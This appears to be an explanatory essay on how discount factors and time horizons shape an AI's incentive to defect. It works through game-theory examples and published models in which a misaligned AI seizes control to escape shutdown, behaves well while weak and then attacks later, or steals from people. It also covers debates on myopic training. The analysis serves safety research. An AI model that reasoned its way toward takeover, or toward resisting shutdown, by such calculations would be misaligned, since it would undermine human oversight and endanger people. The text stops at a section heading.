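# Training AI systems to weigh the long-run costs of defection

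## Discounting, horizons and the cost of defection

In game theory, defection is an action that gains something now at another party's expense, when both would do better if both refrained. Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by scoring what they do and adjusting them to raise the scores. Could developers use it to train an AI system to give the future so much weight that it passes up an immediate gain from defecting because it would lose more later?

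Suppose an AI agent buys parts for a factory from the same supplier every week. The supplier ships on trust and the agent pays afterwards. One week the agent could dispute an invoice it knows is correct and keep the money. The supplier would work out what had happened and demand cash up front from then on, which would cost the factory a little every week. An agent that counts only this week's money will dispute the invoice, while one that counts the next two years of orders will probably pay it, even if it has no fondness for the supplier. The choice depends on how much weight the agent gives to later weeks, which in reinforcement learning is a number the designer sets.

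### How far ahead rewards count

A reward is the number that the training process assigns after each step of an agent's behaviour, such as points in a game or a grader's mark. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward, with later rewards weighted by a discount factor, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1. A reward k steps away counts γᵏ times as much as the same reward now. An agent with γ = 0, which values only the immediate reward, is usually called "myopic" (Rose-Hulman course slides, 2020).

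With γ = 0.99, a reward ten steps away keeps 90 per cent of its value, and one 500 steps away keeps less than 1 per cent. The half-life, the delay that halves a reward's value, is ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69 steps. Practitioners more often quote the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), which is 100 steps. This is the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), so an agent that will collect one point per step forever values the whole stream at 100 points. Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. About 37 per cent of the total weight lies beyond the hundredth step, and a reward 500 steps away outweighs an immediate one if it is more than about 150 times larger.

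These figures mean little without a definition of a step. One hundred steps make a short paragraph if each step is one token of generated text (a word or part of a word), but more than three months if each step is a day.

Designers also divide training into episodes. In the textbook sense, an episode is a run of interaction with a definite end, such as one game of chess. Rewards after the end are left out of the total. If γ = 1 and an episode lasts one hour, training therefore weights rewards equally throughout that hour and ignores any that come later. The period that matters for defection is the one over which training rewards or penalises an action's consequences, and this is not always the period labelled an "episode".

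### The price at which cooperation pays

Game theorists study the supplier's situation in a stripped-down form, the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, compared human players with learning algorithms in this game. With the reward for mutual cooperation at the middle of their three levels, a player's points are:

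| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 40 | 12 |
| Player defects | 50 | 25 |

If the game is played only once, a player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does. Defecting earns 50 instead of 40 if the partner cooperates, and 25 instead of 12 if the partner defects. Two players who each reason correctly therefore get 25 each, when they could have had 40 each by cooperating.

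Repetition changes this, because a partner can answer today's defection tomorrow. The simplest such answer is grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Write δ (delta) for the discount factor of a player in a repeated game. Against grim trigger, cooperating in every round is worth 40 + 40δ + 40δ² + …, or 40/(1−δ). Defecting brings 50 once. After that the partner defects for good, the best reply is to defect as well, and every later round pays 25, for a total of 50 + 25δ/(1−δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

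40/(1−δ) ≥ 50 + 25δ/(1−δ).

Multiplying through by (1−δ) gives 40 ≥ 50 − 25δ, and so δ ≥ (50−40)/(50−25) = 0.4. This is the critical discount factor, the lowest at which cooperating is worth at least as much as defecting and being punished. The defector gains 10 points today and loses 15 points in every later round, and at δ = 0.4 the discounted losses equal the gain.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. Kasberger and colleagues also ran the game with 32 and with 48 points for mutual cooperation. The same formula gives a threshold of 0.72 for 32 points, because players then have little to lose from ending cooperation, and 0.08 for 48 points. This agrees with their remark that rational players can sustain cooperation in all of their treatments except the one that combines 32 points with δ = 0.5.

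The threshold of 0.4 assumes that the player knows the partner is using grim trigger. On that assumption it should be easy to meet, since it corresponds to an effective horizon of less than two rounds and reinforcement-learning designers routinely use discount factors of 0.99. But if the partner is an unconditional defector, a player who cooperates in the first round and then switches to defection loses 13 points, getting 12 in that round instead of 25. The last column of the table below gives the lowest probability of facing grim trigger at which cooperation is worth the risk, if the only alternative is an unconditional defector.

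| δ | Cooperating with grim trigger | Defecting against it | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 57 | 61 | cooperation never pays |
| 0.4 | 67 | 67 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 75 | 72% |
| 0.75 | 160 | 125 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 400 | 275 | 9% |
| 0.99 | 4,000 | 2,525 | 1% |

At δ = 0.5 a correct guess gains 5 points and a wrong one loses 13, so the player has to be right 13 times in 18 to break even. At δ = 0.9 a correct guess gains 125. Economists call the probability in the last column the size of the basin of attraction of "always defect". Kasberger and colleagues point to earlier laboratory work in which people cooperated less where the basin was larger. Patience well above the critical value therefore makes cooperation worth trying with a partner whose intentions are unclear.

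The other generous assumption is that the partner notices at once. If the cheating goes undetected for n rounds, the defector collects 50 points n times before the punishment starts, and the same algebra requires δⁿ ≥ 0.4. For n = 10 the critical discount factor rises to about 0.91, and for n = 100 to about 0.991, which is an effective horizon of roughly 110 rounds. With these payoffs, an agent's effective horizon has to be slightly longer than the time its cheating would stay hidden. An invoice dispute comes to light within a week or two, but a flaw that an agent deliberately leaves in software might stay hidden for years.

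Players also need to be more patient for milder punishments to deter defection. Under win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that cooperates whenever both players made the same choice in the last round, a single defection leads to one round of mutual defection and then a return to cooperation. The defector gains 10 immediately and loses 15 in the next round, so the discount factor δ must be at least 2/3 to deter defection. The advantage is that cooperation can recover from a single mistake, which would end it permanently under grim trigger.

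The general result behind these sums is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. If players are patient enough, almost any pair of average payoffs can result from an equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone. The payoffs must be possible in the game, and each player must get more than they could secure against a hostile partner (25 here). The stronger versions of the theorem also require the threats to be credible, so that carrying out a punishment is in the punisher's interest when the time comes. Grim trigger meets this requirement because once both players expect defection forever, neither can do better than defect.

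The theorem describes which outcomes are possible, including many that nobody would want. Patient players can sustain mutual cooperation at 40 points each, but they can also sustain an arrangement in which one player defects every second round while the other always cooperates. The exploiter then averages 45 points and the victim 26, which the victim accepts because permanent mutual defection would yield only 25. Permanent mutual defection is itself an equilibrium at every discount factor. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium players will reach, and simple learning algorithms often fail to find a cooperative one that exists. A developer who raises an agent's discount factor above the critical value therefore removes one obstacle to cooperation but does not guarantee it.

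### Uncertain endings and known ones

Real interactions end, since the supplier may go bankrupt or the factory may close. Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability p, the continuation probability. A payoff k rounds ahead then arrives with probability pᵏ, so its expected value is pᵏ times its size, just as if it were discounted by a factor of p each round. Experimenters rely on this when they study repeated games in the laboratory. Kasberger and colleagues explain that a random chance of termination is strategically equivalent to discounting if players are risk-neutral, meaning that they value a gamble at its average payoff.

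When an agent discounts future payoffs and may not meet the same partner again, its discount factor is multiplied by the probability of another meeting. With γ = 0.99 and a 30 per cent chance of meeting again, the product is about 0.3, below the threshold of 0.4, so the agent does better by defecting. Training it to have a longer horizon would not change this, because the product is still only 0.3 at γ = 1. A more durable relationship would help, as would a way for later partners to learn what the agent did.

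A known last round is worse for cooperation than an uncertain one. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard argument, called backward induction. Suppose the game lasts exactly ten rounds, with the payoffs above. In the tenth round there are no later rounds to consider, so each player defects, which earns 10 or 13 points more than cooperating, depending on what the other does. In the ninth, both players know that the other will defect in the tenth regardless, so they have no reason to cooperate and they defect again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, and each player finishes with 250 points instead of the 400 they would have earned from steady cooperation. The argument doesn't depend on the discount factor, so it applies even to perfectly patient players.

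The steps of this argument are not equally secure. Defecting in the last round is best whatever a player believes about the other, but every earlier step assumes that the player expects the partner to reason the same way, which may not be true. Pal and colleagues had five language models from 2024 and 2025 play ten rounds against one another. When told that the game would last exactly ten rounds, four of the models cooperated throughout and GPT-5 defected only in the last round, so none extended defection to earlier rounds. A model that does not exploit a known ending may be inclined to cooperate or may not have understood the incentives, and the outcome does not show which.

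The same argument applies to training. If episodes always have the same length and the agent can tell how much time remains, it knows which round is last, and training gives it no reason to avoid defecting in that round. Random episode lengths remove the known last round, as a continuation probability does in a repeated game, and so can support cooperation where a fixed length does not.

### Four things called a horizon

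The training horizon is how far ahead the training signal reaches, as set by the discount factor and the episode. It cannot be longer than the training run. If a run starts in January and finishes in July, no adjustment to the model can have depended on anything that happened more than six months after an action. The actual horizon within that limit is harder to determine. In *Scheming AIs*, a long study of whether models might behave well in training to gain power later, Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes the unit of time that developers call an episode from the period over which training actually pushes a model to care about consequences. Carlsmith's example is a prisoner's dilemma spread over days. Each day an agent can take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent, and the developers call each day an episode. Some training algorithms teach the agent to take the point.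 Others can teach it to pass on the 10 points, which means that training pushed the agent to care about consequences beyond the episode the developers had defined.

The learned horizon is how far ahead the trained system weighs consequences, and the training horizon does not determine it. Carlsmith imagines a model that earns reward for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. It could learn the goal of getting coins within ten minutes or the goal of getting coins over all time. If both goals lead to the same behaviour during those ten minutes, they earn the same reward. Other features of training might still favour one of them, for instance if the unlimited goal is simpler to represent. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which has run for only a few billion years but has produced some people who plan for the next trillion. A goal that extends past the period covered by the training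 signal is called a beyond-episode goal. A system trained with a long horizon may also end up weighing only near-term consequences.

The length of the interaction is the number of rounds that two parties will actually have together, or the probability that there will be another. It is part of the agent's circumstances, so making the agent more patient does not lengthen it, as the multiplication above showed.

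News about AI most often uses "horizon" for a different measure, the task-completion time horizon tracked by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50 per cent. METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve for the probability of success against human time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the leading models of early 2025 at around 50 minutes. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the update found that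 the best models can complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The figure is easy to misread even as a measure of capability. It does not measure how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. A note from one of the measure's originators, published by METR (2026), adds that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. More important for cooperation, the measure does not show what a model values. A model could complete a week-long engineering task while giving no weight to anything that happens after delivery. A system cannot weigh a consequence it cannot foresee, so some capability at long tasks is probably necessary for far-sighted cooperation, but it is far from sufficient.

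All four can differ in a single case. The purchasing agent might have been trained in one-week episodes, care about the factory's finances for years ahead, have three months left with this supplier, and be able to do jobs that take a person two days. Whether it pays the invoice depends on how far ahead it cares and how long it will keep dealing with the supplier. The length of the training episodes and the length of the jobs it can do matter only through their effects on its goals and foresight.

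### Two opposed hopes

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, disagree about how long a horizon these systems should learn.

Some people would like agents that give hardly any weight to future reward. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a post from the alignment forums, argues that a model that behaves well during training in order to act on other goals later is giving up reward now for a larger reward in future. An agent that never makes such a trade has no motive to deceive anyone in this way. The post proposes testing agents with a button that adds 1 point in the current episode and subtracts 10 in the next, which the desired agent presses every time. Carlsmith's analysis gives the idea some support. It considers a goal-directed, somewhat better-than-human model that is aware of its own situation and was trained by standard methods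 on varied long-horizon tasks. Carlsmith put the chance that such a model would fake good behaviour in training to gain power later at about 25 per cent, and thought that training on shorter tasks might lower it.

Short-sightedness is hard to guarantee, however. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, which is the same distinction as that between the training horizon and the learned horizon. Even an agent that cares only about the current episode may leave the button alone. Suppose it believes that its predecessor in the previous episode reasons exactly as it does. If it presses, it infers that the predecessor pressed too, so it expects to gain 1 point from its own press and lose 10 from the predecessor's. If it refrains, it infers that the predecessor also refrained, and it expects 0. It therefore expects to do 9 points better by refraining.

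The opposite hope is based on the repeated game. If an agent's effective horizon is much longer than the time its betrayals could stay hidden, most betrayals leave it worse off, even if its goals are not quite the ones its developers intended. Such an agent leaves the button alone because of the 10 points, and it pays the supplier. This approach is attractive because developers would not need to get the agent's values exactly right, as long as its horizon was long, its partners could notice and respond, and the relationship continued.

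Patience makes an agent give more weight to every delayed payoff, including the payoffs of defection. An agent with γ = 0.99 will give up one point today for 200 points 500 steps later, whether those points come from a supplier's continued trust or from waiting to defect until nobody can punish it. In some models of conflict, the patient party gains most from attempting a takeover.

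## Deciding whether a longer horizon would make an AI safer

Patience can make conflict more attractive, because the benefits of victory may last. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, showed that two rivals may go to war even when neither misjudges the other. A settlement divides what is available today and leaves the opponent able to press its claims again next year. Winning a war can bring a permanent advantage, which compounds if doing better than the opponent today means doing better tomorrow. Most of the reward for fighting therefore comes later, and a short-sighted rival would ignore it. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, tested a theory of this kind in the laboratory and found that open conflict became more likely as the future became more important.

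An AI that could permanently win such a conflict would have the same reason to fight, while one that can only cheat a supplier would not. In one recent model of powerful AI, patience restrains the AI, but in another it leads the AI to seize control.

### A patient AI that takes less

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, imagines an AI so strong that no government can punish it and so dominant that people cannot flee to a rival. It places no value on human welfare. It wants zinc to make paperclips, and people produce the zinc. In each period it can buy zinc at the market price, tax the producers while leaving them enough to keep working, or take everything. If it takes everything, people no longer have a reason to produce much zinc, so there is less to take in every later period.

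Let S be the AI's gain from taking everything, T its gain from a period of taxing, and s what it can take in each period after output has collapsed. Taxing forever is worth T/(1−δ). Taking everything is worth S now and s in every later period, or S + δs/(1−δ). Multiplying both by (1−δ) shows that taxing is at least as good when T ≥ S(1−δ) + δs, which rearranges to

δ(S−s) ≥ S−T.

With S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, this becomes 8δ ≥ 4, so the AI taxes if δ is at least 0.5. If it steals everything instead, it gains 4 today and loses 4 in every later period. At δ = 0.9, taxing is worth 60 and full theft 28. At δ = 0.3, taxing is worth 8.6 and full theft 10.9. The inequality has the same form as the one that gives the critical discount factor for grim trigger, but here the penalty is a fall in output, which happens without anyone deciding to punish the AI.

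Thompson takes the idea from economists' work on autocrats, who have an interest in keeping their subjects productive if they expect to continue taxing them. The same inequality applies to a world with several equally strong AIs, where people who lose everything can move part of their production to a rival's territory. Here, s is what the first AI can still take after those people leave.

Thompson assumes that buying zinc honestly is worth less to the AI than even s, so the AI never buys it, and patience only changes how much it steals. Thompson accepts that such an AI might enslave people, and expects that it would then feed them, educate them and give them medical care to the extent that this raised their output.

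The AI's restraint also depends on its need for human work. If machines could run the mines nearly as well as people do, the AI would lose little by ruining the producers. In the example, raising s from 2 to 5.5 lifts the threshold from 0.5 to 0.89. At s = 6 the threshold is 1, and no AI that discounts the future at all would hold back.

### A patient AI that takes control

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that people still control. The AI earns one unit of reward per step. At each step, its overseers may shut it down permanently, with probability p, after which it earns nothing. The AI can instead seize control, which always works in this model and ends the risk of shutdown. If it does, it loses C units of reward, which represent practical losses such as effort and damage. The AI is misaligned, meaning here that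 its reward includes no penalty for harming or overpowering people.

An AI that cooperates is still running after k steps with probability (1−p)ᵏ, so its future is worth

1 + γ(1−p) + γ²(1−p)² + … = 1/(1−γ(1−p)).

An AI that seizes control goes without reward in the first step, pays C, and then collects one unit per step forever, which is worth γ/(1−γ) − C. If C = 0, the two are equal when (1−p)γ² − 2γ + 1 = 0. The root below 1 is

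γ* = (1−√p)/(1−p),

which simplifies to 1/(1+√p). With a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per step, γ* is about 0.909, an effective horizon of 11 steps. An AI more patient than that does better by seizing control, even though it could expect about 100 steps of operation if it did nothing.

In this costless case, the AI's only reason not to seize control is that it would lose one step of reward. If it could seize control and still collect that reward, any discount factor above zero would make a takeover worthwhile. The figure of 0.909 therefore depends heavily on how long a takeover would interrupt the AI's work.

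Setting the two values equal for a given γ shows the highest cost at which a takeover still pays:

C* = γ/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−p)).

At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, C* is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75, so the AI would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to be rid of a 1 per cent risk. At γ = 0.9 with the same risk, C* is slightly below zero, so the AI would not take control even if it lost no reward by doing so. Lengthening the effective horizon from 10 steps to 100 therefore makes an AI that had no reason to rebel willing to give up a lot of reward to do so.

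Making the AI even more patient makes it less safe. However patient it is, cooperating is never worth more than 1/p, or 100 units, because the overseers will probably turn it off at some point. The value of a takeover has no such limit. At γ = 0.9991 the AI would give up more than 1,000 steps of reward to take over, and for any finite loss of reward, some discount factor is high enough to make the takeover worthwhile.

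### Why the same patience gives opposite results

Thompson's AI loses 4 units in every period after it defects. Saklakov's AI later gains from defecting, because it goes on earning as before and no longer risks shutdown. The difference comes from whether anyone can still punish the AI after it defects, and whether it still needs what people produce.

| Defection | Can anyone punish it afterwards? | Does the AI still need people's output? | A longer horizon favours |
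|---|---|---|---|
| Disputing a correct invoice | Yes | Yes | Paying the supplier |
| Full theft by Thompson's dominant AI | No | Yes | Taxing |
| Takeover by Saklakov's AI | No | No | Takeover |

Saklakov's model assumes that the AI's reward per step stays the same after a takeover, so it implicitly assumes that the AI doesn't need what people produce. Suppose instead that the takeover damages the economy so much that the AI then receives only a fraction of its former reward. At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, a takeover with no other downside benefits the AI only if that fraction is above 51 per cent. At γ = 0.999, the threshold falls to 9 per cent. Dependence on people therefore protects them much better from a fairly patient AI than from an extremely patient one, as long as the AI fears shutdown.

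That fear matters so much because an AI that cooperates expects a shorter future. Its effective discount factor is γ(1−p), so a 1 per cent risk lowers it from 0.99 to 0.9801 and halves the effective horizon to about 50 steps. The factor 1−p is the continuation probability of the repeated game, except that the AI can raise it to 1 by defecting. The larger the risk, the more the AI gains by removing it. At γ = 0.99, the AI would give up at most 8 units to take control if p is 0.001, and almost 90 if p is 0.1. If p is 0.0001, it would not take control even if it had to give up nothing.

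Overseers who become quicker to switch off a worrying AI may therefore give it a stronger motive to rebel. Saklakov concludes from this that if the AI would lose nothing by fighting, and both sides know it, people do best to shut it down first, and no stable peace exists.

However, the model overstates the difficulty in one respect. It defines p as the chance that people shut the AI down because they feel threatened or see it misbehave, but keeps p the same whatever the AI does. The threat of shutdown then can't deter misbehaviour, because behaving well doesn't make shutdown less likely. If overseers instead left a well-behaved AI running and reliably shut down one that cheated, the honest AI would face almost no risk and the cheating AI would lose its whole future, so a more patient AI would have more reason to be honest. Overseers can thus keep the ability to shut an AI down and still reduce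 its motive for takeover, provided they rarely shut down an AI that has done nothing wrong. This is hard to arrange, because developers also retire AI systems for reasons unrelated to conduct, such as the arrival of a better one.

### An illustrative middle range

The following illustration, which neither author proposes, combines the two thresholds using invented payoffs. An AI under human control faces a shutdown risk p and has ordinary dealings with people. As in the example above, cheating them earns it 10 once and 2 in each later step, while restraint earns it 6 in every step. The AI could also seize control and would be certain to succeed. A takeover would not change those dealings, so an AI that had already cheated would go on earning 2.

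Restraint in ordinary dealings requires γ to be at least 0.5/(1−p). If a takeover would lose the AI no ordinary reward, the AI has no incentive to attempt it only when γ is at most 1/(1+√p). With p = 0.01, the AI has no incentive for either kind of defection if γ is between 0.505 and 0.909. The last column of the table shows how the upper limit changes if a takeover would lose the AI ten steps of ordinary reward.

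| Shutdown risk per step | Cheating pays below | A free takeover pays above | A takeover costing ten steps pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.501 | 0.969 | 0.991 |
| 1% | 0.505 | 0.909 | 0.975 |
| 10% | 0.556 | 0.760 | 0.943 |
| 25% | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.930 |

If an AI gives up no reward to attempt a takeover, the safe range of discount factors disappears at a shutdown risk of 25 per cent. It disappears at a much lower risk if cheating is hard to detect. In the prisoner's dilemma with 40 points for mutual cooperation, cheating that stays hidden for ten rounds is worthwhile unless the discount factor, γ, is at least 0.91. A shutdown risk of 1 per cent raises the required γ to about 0.92, which is above the 0.909 at which a takeover that sacrifices no reward becomes worthwhile. A horizon long enough to deter well-hidden cheating can therefore be long enough to make rebellion worthwhile.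 If takeover means giving up ten steps of reward, there is again a safe range, between 0.92 and 0.975.

Developers can't use this table to choose a training setting, because the payoffs are made up and a step here may not be the same length as a step in training. The direction of the effects is more useful. Anything that reduces the AI's payoff from takeover, or makes shutdown less likely for a well-behaved AI, increases how long the AI's horizon can safely be. A developer who lengthens an AI's horizon to make it honest in small matters is therefore relying on security measures to keep it from attempting a takeover.

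### A takeover that might fail or take time

Saklakov assumes that takeover always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability q and that failure leaves the AI with nothing. With p = 0.01 and no other costs, an AI with γ = 0.99 gains from an attempt only if q is above 51 per cent, the same figure as the fraction of reward worked out earlier. A 9 per cent chance is enough at γ = 0.999, and a chance of one in a thousand is enough at γ = 0.99999, an effective horizon of 100,000 steps. These thresholds assume that the AI is risk-neutral, and a risk-averse AI would need better odds.

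A chance of failure also gives the AI a reason to wait. Saklakov acknowledges that the analysis would be more complex if delay made takeover easier or more likely to succeed. Suppose an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success now and would have a 90 per cent chance after the AI had spent 50 steps growing more capable. At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, attacking at once is worth about 10 units, cooperating forever about 50, and cooperating for 50 steps before attacking about 64. A less patient AI, with γ = 0.9, does slightly better by never attacking. Good behaviour from a patient AI while it is weak is therefore poor evidence of what it will do later.

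Any takeover plan also needs time to succeed and further time for the AI to use what it has won. Carlsmith, in *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, therefore lists an "adequate temporal horizon" among the conditions for an AI to want to take over the world. An AI that cares only about fetching coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that would take longer than that. In Saklakov's model, if the AI has to go without reward for ten steps while it takes over, instead of one, the threshold at p = 0.01 rises from 0.909 to about 0.971. For 100 steps, the threshold is about 0.992, an effective horizon of roughly 125 steps. A short horizon is therefore a safeguard against slow takeovers, but it weakens as AI systems become able to act faster.

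Carlsmith thinks classic arguments for AI risk are weak on this point. They often assume an AI that cares about the whole future of the universe. But the usual reason for expecting long horizons is that developers will want AI systems to do things like earn money over the next year, which supports only a concern with the next year or so. In a comment on Carlsmith's post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that developers will also train AI systems to obey the law, follow ordinary ethics and avoid harming people, and that these aims are at least partly unlimited in time. If Kokotajlo is right, an AI could acquire some long-term concerns even if no one tried to lengthen its horizon. Those concerns might not lead it towards takeover, since a concern to obey the law is also a reason not to attempt one.

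### Lifespan, patience and "almost all" goals

Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient, weighing the future more heavily than a mortal human would. Thompson reasons that because people can back up a digital system, it has no natural lifespan, and most of its existence lies in the future.

The inference confuses how long an agent will exist with how much it cares about what happens then. An immortal agent with γ = 0 would still take everything today. An AI's concern for later periods comes from its training and goals, and a backup doesn't increase it. A backup also doesn't guarantee continued operation, since a stored copy that nobody runs collects no zinc. Thompson's dominant AI could make sure that it kept running, but an AI that its developer expects to replace next year can't count on that. If long-lived AI systems did turn out to be patient, Saklakov's model gives a reason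 to worry about the period before they become dominant, when they would still have a risk of shutdown to remove.

Saklakov's Proposition 1 is stronger than the model supports. According to it, a misaligned AI has a positive incentive to take control for "almost all reward functions", except in odd cases where the AI would rather be off. The threshold derived above contradicts this. An AI that earns one unit per step has an ordinary reward function, but with γ = 0.5 and p = 0.5 it loses a third of a unit by taking control, even if takeover has no cost. Saklakov's own table of examples includes this case and labels it roughly indifferent, although the loss is a quarter of what the AI would get by cooperating. At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, a takeover that costs 50 units also leaves the AI worse off. The incentive therefore depends on the AI's patience, the shutdown risk and the cost of takeover.

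The proposition borrows from theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines. That paper describes an agent that can enter a room on the right, enter a room on the left, or shut itself down. The right-hand room leaves it the most options, and shutdown leaves it none. According to the theorems, going right ranks above going left, and going left above shutting down, for most reward functions and at any discount rate.

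In that example the agent chooses whether to enter the shutdown state, whereas Saklakov's AI chooses whether to give up reward to remove a small chance that somebody else will shut it down. A preference for staying on does not determine how much reward the AI would give up for that, just as most people would rather not die in a car crash but still drive to work. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* points out that Turner and colleagues also still need to explain how avoiding shutdown would lead to people losing power. Saklakov's thresholds partly explain this by giving conditions under which an AI would overpower people to stay on, but those conditions include a sufficiently long horizon.

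### Making future dealings worth more

An AI has less reason to seize control if it has more to lose by doing so. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) therefore proposes giving advanced AI systems the legal rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. At present a company owns its AI, may delete it at will and keeps whatever it earns. A misaligned AI in that position already expects its owner to turn it off or retrain it, so it has no future to protect and threatening to punish it would achieve little.

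Salib and Goldstein describe this situation as a prisoner's dilemma between people and AI. If one side attacks while the other holds back, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both hold back, each gets 3,000, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. A contract not to attack would not help, since no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts could enforce small contracts, such as one for an AI to design a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each of these deals is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals each side's total passes the 5,000 that an attack would have brought.

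This sum gives the last deal as much weight as the first. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting would generally just mean that cooperation needed more rounds. But with a discount factor of δ, even an endless series of deals is worth only 3/(1−δ). At δ = 0.99 that is 300, so no number of extra deals will bring it to 5,000. The total exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994, an effective horizon of about 1,667 deals. The threshold is lower if trade is larger relative to the prize. With 100 deals in progress at once, it falls to 0.94. In the article's appendix, where each round of trade brings 4 and ending the game brings 10, it is 0.6.

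On these assumptions, a longer horizon favours peace, but any remaining risk of shutdown weakens the effect. If the AI faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of shutdown between deals, trade is worth at most 3,000 to it, however patient it is, and attacking is again the better choice. The legal rights therefore have to make the AI's survival more secure as well as let it trade.

The result also assumes that a successful attack brings a single fixed gain, but someone who seizes a factory can run it for years. If an attack brought the AI 5 units in every later period and trade brought it 3, no amount of patience would make it prefer trade. Salib and Goldstein's case must then be that war destroys much of what the attacker hopes to seize, while trade keeps creating new wealth. That depends on how destructive the war would be and how much people can offer the AI in trade.

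Salib and Goldstein argue that people could have something to offer an AI for a long time, even if it surpasses them at every task. Suppose an AI wants above all to discover prime numbers and is short of computer chips. Each hour of computing it spends controlling repair robots is an hour not spent on primes, so it does better to pay people to maintain its servers. Thompson makes a similar argument about zinc. But the argument fails if people also need the scarce resource. An AI short of energy would do the repairs itself and take the power that keeps people alive. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI with unlimited power would have no reason to trade, and they direct their proposal at systems of roughly human ability, with wide margins on either side.

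Even when trade is worth more than attack, each side has to trust the other not to attack first. This makes the game a stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation and mutual attack are both equilibria. If a lifetime of trade is worth 5,001, cooperating makes sense only if a player is 99.9 per cent sure that the other will cooperate too. At 6,000 the required confidence falls to 50 per cent, and at 10,000 to about 17 per cent. Patience well above the minimum therefore helps, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma against an unknown partner. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting rights early, while AI systems are still too weak to threaten anyone, because giving up something real would show that people meant to cooperate.

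Another objection is that an AI that outgrows its partners has no reason to keep agreements it made when it was weaker. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, considers a bargain in which people let a young AI grow into a superintelligence in return for a share of the universe's resources. The page argues that AI systems are unlikely to acquire anything like the human sense of honour, which evolved among people who dealt with each other repeatedly, and that nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking its word.

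A sincere promise would not solve the problem either, because people could not distinguish it from a lie or from a mistake by the AI about what it will later want. The page compares them to used-car buyers who cannot tell a working car from a broken one. Programs that can examine each other are better able to cooperate. Researchers at MIRI, an AI safety institute, designed a program called FairBot that cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and they proved that any two FairBots cooperate. People cannot yet inspect an AI this way, least of all to find out what it will become. A longer horizon would not help, because patience gives an agent no reason to keep a promise when nothing it values depends on keeping it.

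The objection is strong against a single grand bargain with a future superintelligence, but weaker against the small contracts Salib and Goldstein have in mind, which both sides complete while courts still work and each still wants the next deal. *If Anyone Builds It* allows that weaker AI systems may keep their deals. Salib and Goldstein therefore disagree with the book mostly about how long people will be able to hurt or help AI systems, and whether a peace that held during that time would leave people any better placed afterwards.

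Thompson proposes making the AI pay first, so that people can trade with it without relying on its word. Suppose the AI is far too strong to punish and will deal with people only once. It will steal any surplus they have already produced. They can instead produce only what they need to live on and offer to produce zinc for the AI if it pays in advance. Because the AI has to wait for the zinc, it accepts if its discount factor for the delay is at least the value of ignoring people divided by the value of the zinc. If these values are 3 and 5, the threshold is 0.6. Patience thus helps people even in a single dealing, as long as the AI needs the zinc and has no better way to get it than paying, such as forcing people to work.

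## Setting the horizon in training

Developers influence an AI system's horizon through its training settings. Four of these determine how long after an action a reward can still affect what the system learns: the discount factor, the episode length, the use of estimates for what happens after a cut-off, and the timing of the reward.

Most of the methods discussed here adjust the probability of each action according to the rewards that followed it. After a batch of episodes, the algorithm computes a return for every action,

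G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward for the action itself, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. It then makes an action more likely if its return beat a baseline, such as the average return, and less likely if it fell short. A later reward can affect an action only by entering this sum or an estimate that stands in for part of it.

### The discount factor

Suppose an agent trains on very long prisoner's dilemmas with the payoffs used earlier (40 each for mutual cooperation, 50 for defecting against a cooperator, 25 each for mutual defection), always against a partner who plays grim trigger. At γ = 0.3, the return from the opening move is 57.1 if the agent always cooperates and 60.7 if it always defects, so training makes defection more likely if the agent tries both. With the same partner and payoffs but γ = 0.5, the returns are 80 and 75, and training makes cooperation more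 likely.

At γ = 0 the sum contains only the immediate reward r₀, so the algorithm compares 50 for defecting with 40 for cooperating and favours defection whatever the partner does next. Even then, an outer round of selection that keeps the agents with the best long-run results can produce far-sighted behaviour.

### The end of the episode

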